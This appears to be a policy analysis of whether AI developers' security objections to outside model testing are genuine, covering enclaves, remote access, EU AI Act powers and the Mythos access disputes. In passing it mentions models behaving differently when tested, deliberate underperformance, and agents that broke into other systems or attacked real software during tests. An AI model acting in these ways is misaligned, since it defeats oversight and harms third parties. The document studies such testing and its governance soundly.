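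According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet political leadership had concluded by the mid-1980s that the armed forces were resisting more to hide waste and incompetence than to preserve military strength. If so, the generals' security objection had become at least partly a pretext, and their superiors were the people best placed to notice. However, the evidence comes from memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, and politicians who overruled the generals had reason to portray them unfavorably.

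An embarrassing weakness can also be a security risk if it is revealed. Britain opposed inspection between the world wars partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. British ministers feared that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, would then stop believing the promise. An AI developer with weak safeguards might likewise be ashamed of them and also rightly afraid that criminals would learn how to get past them. A critic who shows that a test would embarrass the developer has therefore shown a motive for a pretext, but has not ruled out a genuine security reason.

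The American side of the missile talks is a better test, because the US government had to respond when the Soviet Union accepted its demand. In March 1987 the United States proposed letting each side's inspectors visit any suspicious site at short notice, with no right of refusal. An official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Soviets could in principle demand to see the CIA's headquarters (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*). According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union had rejected an earlier version of the proposal in the talks of 1980–83.

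Declassified documents described in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that this time the Soviets accepted the March proposal, to the Americans' surprise, and were willing to go further. In August the Reagan administration withdrew much of its own demand. Officials said the main reason was that American intelligence agencies and European allies opposed Soviet visits to sensitive Western sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. They also noted that the Soviet Union had agreed in July to give up these missiles worldwide. It would have to destroy the factories and maintenance sites too, so secret missiles would be harder to keep.

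The security objection was probably genuine, although it looks suspicious that it became decisive only after the Soviets had said yes. Jack Mendelsohn, of the private Arms Control Association, told Time that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean for America. The agencies had little reason to calculate the risk while Moscow was certain to refuse. A late objection is therefore weaker evidence of pretext when the danger has only just become real.

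The original demand was itself partly insincere. Time reported that some hard-liners, whose stated concern was cheating, had valued strict inspection because they expected it to make the Soviets reject an agreement. The Soviets' acceptance exposed this, because people who mainly wanted assurance should have welcomed it. An outside tester of AI models can likewise ask for more access than it needs and then publicise the developer's refusal.

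The two governments finally agreed on narrower inspection. One Soviet factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American inspectors used a sensor at the factory's exit that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted one. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846.

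The arrangement didn't make cheating impossible. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director said that only a right to inspect anywhere at any time, without refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that giving the Soviets the same right was against American interests. But he added that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles or train troops to use them without being detected. A workable treaty therefore needed less thorough inspection than originally demanded, which let both sides protect their secrets.

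### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for such conflicts. Any member can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected government can't simply refuse, but it can manage the inspectors' access. Its staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. They may also let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

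A government that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. This obligation makes the procedure useful for recognising a pretext. Suppose officials cover a control panel, saying it would reveal an industrial secret. That explanation is plausible if they let inspectors sample the pipes behind the panel, but much less plausible if they refuse the samples too and offer nothing in exchange. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds log-probabilities to protect its architecture could offer more time with the model, or run the tester's calculations on its own machines and return only the results.

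Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections, but no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The convention therefore shows that governments could agree on rules that allow inspection while protecting secrets, but it provides much less evidence about whether a government with something to hide would obey them.

### Carmakers and their software

In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked the copyright authorities to let independent researchers examine the software in cars. American copyright law forbids breaking digital locks on software, and researchers feared this covered their work. According to EFF, manufacturers objected that people with access to the code would violate emissions laws.

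The Volkswagen scandal broke on 18 September, while the authorities were still deciding. Ars Technica reported that as many as 11 million of the company's diesel cars contained "defeat device" software that made them appear cleaner in official tests than they were on the road. The car industry's warning that outsiders who read its code would cause pollution now looked very much like a pretext, because one of its largest companies had been using code to hide pollution.

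But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had raised the same objection. In a letter that Green Car Reports' *Carmakers Lobby to Keep Software Secret Despite VW Emission Scandal* dates to 17 July, the agency opposed the exemptions because it feared that owners would modify their engines for power or fuel economy. It also worried that the exemptions would make it harder to act against companies selling equipment that defeats pollution controls, according to Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office*. The EPA had nothing to gain from Volkswagen's secret and was among those the company had deceived.

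A sincere regulator made the argument, so a sincere carmaker could have made it too. The objection alone is almost no evidence of any company's motive. The scandal gives Volkswagen, but not General Motors, a strong motive to keep researchers away. Critics of AI developers would likewise be wrong to treat one company's bad conduct as proof that its rivals' similar objections are dishonest.

How well the reason fits the refusal is more informative. The worry was about people changing a car's software, but a researcher can read the code for flaws without putting an altered car on the road. Owners who changed their cars would still have had to obey emissions law. The authorities eventually found a measure less restrictive than a ban. They allowed good-faith research into security flaws in cars but delayed the change by 12 months so that other agencies could review it, according to IP Intelligence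 Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec. 1201* (2015).

EFF argued that copyright law had shielded Volkswagen's code from investigation. The National Law Review's *Did the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Hinder Researchers* (2015) questions whether the law delayed the discovery. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by driving the cars and measuring their exhaust, which required no access to the software. Testers with shallow access can therefore sometimes catch a deception even when a company keeps its code secret, but the West Virginia researchers needed Volkswagen's admission or its code to learn why the cars polluted so much.

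## Do developers accept testing arrangements that protect their models?

Offering a developer a secure arrangement fairly tests its motives only if the arrangement removes the danger the developer cited. Protecting a model's weights, for example, does little to address a company's fear of misuse.

### Remote access with deeper tools

With ordinary remote access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Deeper access also lets the tester send small programs for the developer's server to run. For example, a tester who suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test could write code that gives the model a thousand texts, half of them from tests, and records the activations at one layer. The server checks that the code requests only permitted data, runs it and sends back the activations, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The tester can then compare the two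 halves to find out whether the model's internal state differs during a test.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access because the tester can run almost any procedure on the model without copying it. The paper cites NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, two projects that already provide tools for studying large models' internals.

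This arrangement removes most of the risk that a tester will take the weights. It protects trade secrets less well, because activations and log-probabilities can reveal how the developer built the model. The developer can return fewer of them or add random noise, but that makes the test less accurate. If the noise can shift a result by two percentage points either way, a tester can't reliably tell a model that lies in 1 per cent of conversations from one that lies in 3 per cent.

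Remote access also gives outsiders a new way in. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote testing by how much capability and malice each requires of an attacker. The threats range from someone accidentally posting a login key publicly to a foreign intelligence service breaking into the tester's systems. Many of the simpler threats are easy to guard against. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each tester's job requires. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, but it would find no copy of the weights on the tester's machines.

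### Work on the developer's premises

On-site testers use the developer's computers in its building. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, such as background checks, escorts, rooms for reading sensitive documents and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. With these in place, a developer could let testers examine a model's internals directly.

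Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format because the developer keeps full control. Its main weakness is that testers can remember a trade secret that fits into a few sentences after they leave. It is also expensive, since the developer has to supply computers and staff to supervise the visitors. Testers may also have to reveal secrets of their own. A government tester with secret questions about pathogens, for example, would have to type them into the developer's machine.

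In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site testing was not yet feasible, because governments might treat foreign inspectors as an intrusion and suspect them of spying, and because AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. Several visits took place in 2026, and private testers chosen by the developers conducted most of them.

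### How protected hardware works

Remote and on-site testing both hide the weights from the tester but show the tester's questions to the developer. If those questions are used to train a later model, deliberately or by accident, that model's score will overstate its ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

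A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask and colleagues, who work for Google and four other organisations, describe a test that goes roughly like this:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer put into the chip. Both parties compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If anybody has changed the software, the fingerprints won't match.
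3. If necessary, the developer uploads a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one, so that the tester can write the test without seeing the original.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
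6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party the two have chosen, and shuts down.

The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still break the secrecy if they conspired. Researchers have also found flaws in earlier enclaves, some of which leaked information through side effects such as timing. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data and so need no trusted chip, but Tlaie and Farrell judge them far from ready for modern language models.

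### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, first tried an enclave for AI testing in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Neither organisation risked a real secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential tests.

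Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The computer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time agreeing on what to run. The tester could also see the model's whole architecture, which the developer of a closed model would want to hide.

On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that used real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google already sold. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a private tester, examined it using questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks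 and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions or answers.

Trask and colleagues write that the protected hardware reduces computing speed by less than 5 per cent, a figure they take from the chip's manufacturer, Nvidia. They say the main burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

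Gemini depended on proprietary code that the engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also verified the enclave's signed report, so AVERI's assurance that Google couldn't read its questions depended partly on trusting Google.

Google also ran the test on its own cloud, so its weights never left its infrastructure. The pilot is therefore evidence that an enclave can protect a tester's questions, but weaker evidence that a developer will trust an enclave on someone else's computer.

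The pilot also used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need large clusters. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between many chips could leak information about a model. A developer could therefore sincerely say that enclaves aren't ready for its largest model, though it would be harder to say this about a small one.

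Governments are paying for some of the missing work. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that meet developers' security requirements. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme by AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect weights without slowing models down too much.

### Vetting and logging

Vetting and logging apply more to people than to machines. The developer checks who the testers are and has them sign confidentiality agreements with clear penalties. During the test, it records who sent each request and who opened each file. Charnock and colleagues also suggest dividing the work so that no single tester sees everything. These measures can't physically stop a determined thief, but they make theft riskier and help the developer trace a leak.

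Logs are also the most direct protection against misuse. A developer that reads them can notice a tester asking for help with a real cyberattack and end that person's access. AISI has a good reason to keep its methods secret, but developers lose this protection if they agree to its request not to log its tests. As a compromise, the tester could keep a tamper-proof log and open it only after an incident. Tlaie and Farrell propose permanent records of this kind for regulators and investigators.

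Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. A confidentiality agreement would weaken it if it forbade testers to report a serious danger.

The tester's own security also matters. The AI Security Institute published an update on 1 October 2026, about two months after its accident with Mythos 5. The update described the security changes the institute had made to its tests and the work that remained. A developer that had paused co-operation because of the accident could compare those changes with its own requirements.

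### What the arrangements leave exposed

The table shows how far each arrangement answers the four objections.

| Arrangement | Theft of weights | Leak of trade secrets | Espionage by the tester's government | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access with deeper tools | Mostly removed | Reduced if the developer limits the data | Weights safe, abilities revealed | Developer can watch and block requests |
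| On-site work | Mostly removed | Reduced, but testers remember things | Weights safe, abilities revealed | Developer can supervise |
| Protected hardware | Mostly removed if the hardware is sound | Mostly removed | Weights safe, abilities revealed | Developer can't see the requests |
| Vetting and logging | Deterred | Deterred | Little protection | Deterred and easier to detect |

None of these arrangements stops a tester from learning what a model can do, because that is the purpose of the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter design in which each side learns only the final result. Suppose a tester submits 50 questions about dangerous pathogens, and the hardware marks the answers and reports only that the model got 41 right. The tester gets no dangerous instructions, which greatly reduces the risk of misuse. But the tester still learns that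 the model can answer most of the questions, and can't study the nine wrong answers for signs that the model failed on purpose.

A developer could therefore reject all four arrangements without contradicting itself if it sincerely feared what a foreign government might learn about its model's abilities. Its refusal of remote access would be much weaker evidence of a pretext than the same refusal by a developer that said it was worried about the security of its weights.

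### What developers have accepted

Developers routinely allow remote testing by outsiders they have chosen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others had tested its Gemini 3 model. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists look for ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Both developers take part voluntarily, though the work produces some of the most useful information a criminal could steal.

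Developers have also found ways to share conclusions without sharing the secrets behind them. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. OpenAI could do this with almost no effort and without revealing any documents, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let METR or Apollo staff work inside the companies, in Apollo's case for four months. In the autumn OpenAI let in two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, for three weeks.

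A developer that lets outsiders work in its offices for months can't easily argue that a remote interface is too dangerous for the same people. It could still consider the interface too dangerous for testers it trusts less. These agreements weaken the general claim that outside testing can't be done securely, but they don't show why a developer refused another tester.

Developers have done much less with protected hardware. Google has used it with a small model already on sale, and Anthropic has tried it only with a stand-in. No developer is known to have put an unreleased frontier model into an enclave for an outside tester. The engineering problems are enough to explain this, so treating it as a refusal would be unfair.

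No developer is publicly known to have rejected a specific testing arrangement that would have removed the danger it cited. This is only weak evidence that developers' objections are genuine, because testers usually make these offers in private, and a rejection might never become public.

### ENISA's five months of waiting for Mythos

The best-documented negotiation over secure access is between Anthropic and the European Union. The EU began pressing for access in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Anthropic repeatedly justified limiting access by citing the model's skill at finding security flaws and the resulting potential for misuse. This security concern explains why Anthropic limited access in general, but not why it left out ENISA in particular.

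The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that the two sides met four or five times without much progress. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, the EU's executive, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos at the Parliament, citing short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission warned that it would ensure access if necessary once its new powers began in August.

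Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

Anthropic's offer did not give ENISA immediate access. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed", an ENISA spokesperson said. A source close to the talks, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, said the parties first had to create a framework for "secure access" on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* also reports that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards.

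The *Financial Times*, cited by heise online, reported that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. An agency that uses the model to find flaws in its own software may also reveal those flaws to Anthropic, so at least part of the negotiation was about protecting the tester's secrets from the developer.

In June a US order forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. One news report said that ENISA lost its access because of the order. But an ENISA official had said after the offer that the agency had no active access, so the order probably interrupted preparations rather than a test. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that when access to Mythos 5, released in the meantime, was restored, it was at first only for approved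 American organisations. Public accounts don't establish whether Anthropic or the government set that limit.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Neither ENISA nor AISI received Mythos 5.1, the latest version.

### Who caused the delay?

ENISA waited about 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the Commission's confirmation. Anthropic made its offer roughly 53 days into that period. It was responsible for most of the wait before the offer, since it decided who could use the model.

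Responsibility for the other 103 days is harder to assign. The American order can explain the delay only in June at most, which leaves more than ten weeks. Europe probably spent some of that time building safeguards. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are planning a common approach to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. This suggests that the EU lacked suitable facilities in June. But Techzine also describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access, and nobody has published either side's proposals.

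Political pressure may have helped end the wait. ENISA gained access about five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Few of the terms of ENISA's access to Mythos are public. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it joined a programme that had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO. The Next Web reported in June that members reach the model through Anthropic's interface or large cloud services. If ENISA does too, the weights stay on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control.

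Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, so outsiders don't know whether its safeguards against hacking are switched on. They also don't know how long the access lasts, who may see the results, or whether ENISA may measure the model's ability to attack as well as to defend. If ENISA uses the model only to find flaws in its own software, its role is closer to that of a customer than an outside tester.

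Anthropic eventually accepted a restricted arrangement, and the restriction to defensive use fits its stated fear of misuse. Fear that the weights would be stolen is a poor explanation for the delay if ENISA was always going to connect remotely. Fear of misuse is only slightly better, because if all 200 organisations carried an equal risk, leaving out ENISA would have reduced the total by only 0.5 per cent. Anthropic could also have proposed the same restriction in April.

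However, a company that sincerely feared misuse might well have started with a few partners and added others slowly. Unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, which gave Anthropic good reason for caution. No public account shows Anthropic rejecting a safeguard that Europe proposed, or Europe rejecting one that Anthropic required. The case is therefore weak evidence of a pretext. This test can't be applied to ENISA's exclusion from Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic has given no reason for it.

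### What the EU can demand

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Next Web therefore went too far when it wrote in June that the Act had no way to compel an American company to share its most powerful model.

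The request must set a deadline and state the fines for failing to give access, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly sales. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer could use that dialogue to propose a safer form of access.

A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. Its subjects include the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that access under the draft could extend to the model's weights and the machines that host it. The draft also required the Commission to specify the components and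 conditions of access in each decision. It allowed safeguards for the confidentiality of evaluations, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

Article 78 of the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattack and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties address part of the trade-secret objection. They don't prove that the Commission's computers could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service, so a developer could obey the law and still reasonably argue for providing remote access instead of a copy of the weights.

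The Commission's power has two weak points, its legal scope and its staffing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The Commission may therefore have its weakest claim to the unreleased models that testers most want to see. The Act also might not apply to a model that a company offers only to approved American organisations, since it covers models that companies place on the EU market. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36.

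### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice calls for more outside testing than the AI Act does. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the Code's term for very large-scale dangers. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the written chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

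The Code lets a signatory skip outside testing only if somebody has already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Neither exception mentions theft or espionage. The Code instead requires evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, so a signatory that worries about leaks is supposed to choose a careful evaluator and agree on precautions.

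A signatory that wanted to avoid scrutiny could still try to use the second exception by setting security requirements so high that no evaluator met them, then reporting that it had found no qualified evaluator. To judge such a claim, the Commission would need to know which requirements the evaluators had failed and whether the signatory applied the same ones to its contractors and business partners.

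The Code also leaves the depth of access open to argument, because it calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On their reading, a signatory could sometimes satisfy the Code by letting testers see only a model's answers. That may be reasonable for a minor update, but Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper access when a new model is much more capable than the last.

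### No formal proceedings by early December

By 6 December 2026 the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in October the Commission had sent both companies requests for information about the agents that broke into other organisations' systems that summer. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

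Neither company is known to have raised a security objection in its reply. The dispute so far concerns the Act's exemption for research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. This is a disagreement about jurisdiction, not a refusal of outside testing on security grounds.

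The October requests also asked for information about accidents and, as far as is known, did not ask for access to a model. No developer has yet had to answer a public demand under Article 92. If one did and objected on security grounds, the Commission could offer remote access or on-site work and see whether the developer accepted.

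## Are foreign testers treated differently from domestic ones?

It is hard to judge from ENISA's case how American developers treat foreign testers, because ENISA was new to testing frontier models and a developer might have hesitated over it whatever its nationality. Britain's AISI is a better case, because it had tested American models for years, often alongside its American counterpart, CAISI. If a developer admits CAISI but turns AISI away, it can't plausibly give AISI's inexperience as the reason.

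Treating foreign testers differently from domestic ones would not by itself suggest a pretext, since a developer that sincerely feared foreign espionage would do the same. It is more useful to ask whether a developer that once trusted AISI stopped doing so, and what happened in between.

### AISI's access before June 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working voluntarily with AISI and CAISI on their models' safeguards, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic gave government researchers model versions from several stages of development, configurations it never offered to the public, and internal security information, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

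In April 2026 the UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview. The model completed AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's ENISA was still asking for access to the same model. Anthropic therefore did not treat all foreign testers alike, and it treated AISI much like an American one.

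One possible reason is that AISI can't penalize developers. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA is a separate agency, but the Commission, which pressed Anthropic on ENISA's behalf, also enforces the AI Act.

Meanwhile the American government widened its own access in May, when it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements did not reduce AISI's access. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, AISI, the American government and several private organisations all tested its safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

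### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government vetting before release. Officials had reportedly shortened this period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI adds that the government would see each model before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered. The order came three months before AISI missed out on a new model.

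Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied inside America as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

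The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding, and said any power to block a model should be used only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

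As worded, the order barred AISI's British staff from both models. American testers could continue, and CAISI examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards before the controls ended. American companies such as Dragos and Cisco also kept access to the older Mythos Preview, and Constantin observes that this was because of the export rule, not merit. The government had put AISI and CAISI in very different positions, and Anthropic had publicly opposed this.

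On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 of them, would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

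The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Only American organisations had access to Mythos 5 for the time being. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still co-ordinating with the government about its other partners, domestic and international. AISI nevertheless had access to Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests.

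### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the launch but had given comparable American organisations access. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed by The Next Web, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before release.

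Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, AISI could test it like any other customer, but by then the results could not affect the launch, and AISI did not have access to the version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic did not explain AISI's exclusion. Its announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes both passages, and neither mentions theft, espionage or misuse by a tester. The model's system card, a technical report released with it, describes a different limit, with direct access restricted to "vetted individuals and organizations". AISI had already tested two earlier Mythos models, so it would surely have passed any reasonable vetting.

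Outside organizations did test the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed review of the system card, describes how METR measured the model's ability to do AI research. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours looking for ways past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and two other companies, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, also attacked them.

At almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before its public release. The British government pointed this out when journalists asked about Anthropic. It also said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its partners, including Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

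| Model | Who could use it | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | Tested it in April |
| Fable 5, June | The public | Tested its safeguards before release |
| Mythos 5, July | Selected American organisations | Tested it in July |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Selected American organisations | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The public | Tested it before release |

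Mythos 5 is the closest comparison. Like Mythos 5.1, it was a model with reduced safeguards that Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, yet AISI had access to it. The match isn't exact, because AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, after its release. But a model with reduced safeguards is about as dangerous in a tester's hands the month after its launch as the month before. That leaves Ticong's question of why Mythos 5.1 was different.

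### The White House's request and its withdrawal

On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly understood the request to cover these models and counted it as AISI's second setback of the month.

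The White House was asking for a delay rather than a ban, but the delay could easily use up all the time before a launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 October and plans to release it on 31 October. If American officials use the full 30 days that the June order allows, AISI gets the model on the same day as everybody else. It could test earlier only if the Americans finished early or the developer postponed the launch, which costs money. Even a fortnight would be too short for AISI's deepest tests.

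AISI had no right to insist on testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, had already argued after AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 that an institute without that right "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and would again let developers give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the new policy also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

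### When is unequal treatment justified?

Some tests depend on government secrets. A tester can't check whether a model has worked out an unpublished fact about nuclear weapons without already knowing the fact, and a government may tell it only to people with the right security clearance. CAISI can work with cleared American experts on these tests. That is a good reason to give them to CAISI, but it is irrelevant to whether AISI may test a model for deception, which requires no secrets.

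American prosecutors can also act more easily against domestic testers. They can immediately charge an American tester who sells a developer's secrets, but they would have to ask Britain to extradite a British official. They could do very little if a hostile government had ordered its own official to take the secrets. The difference is modest for AISI, since Britain has an extradition treaty with the United States and can prosecute its civil servants for leaks under its own secrecy laws.

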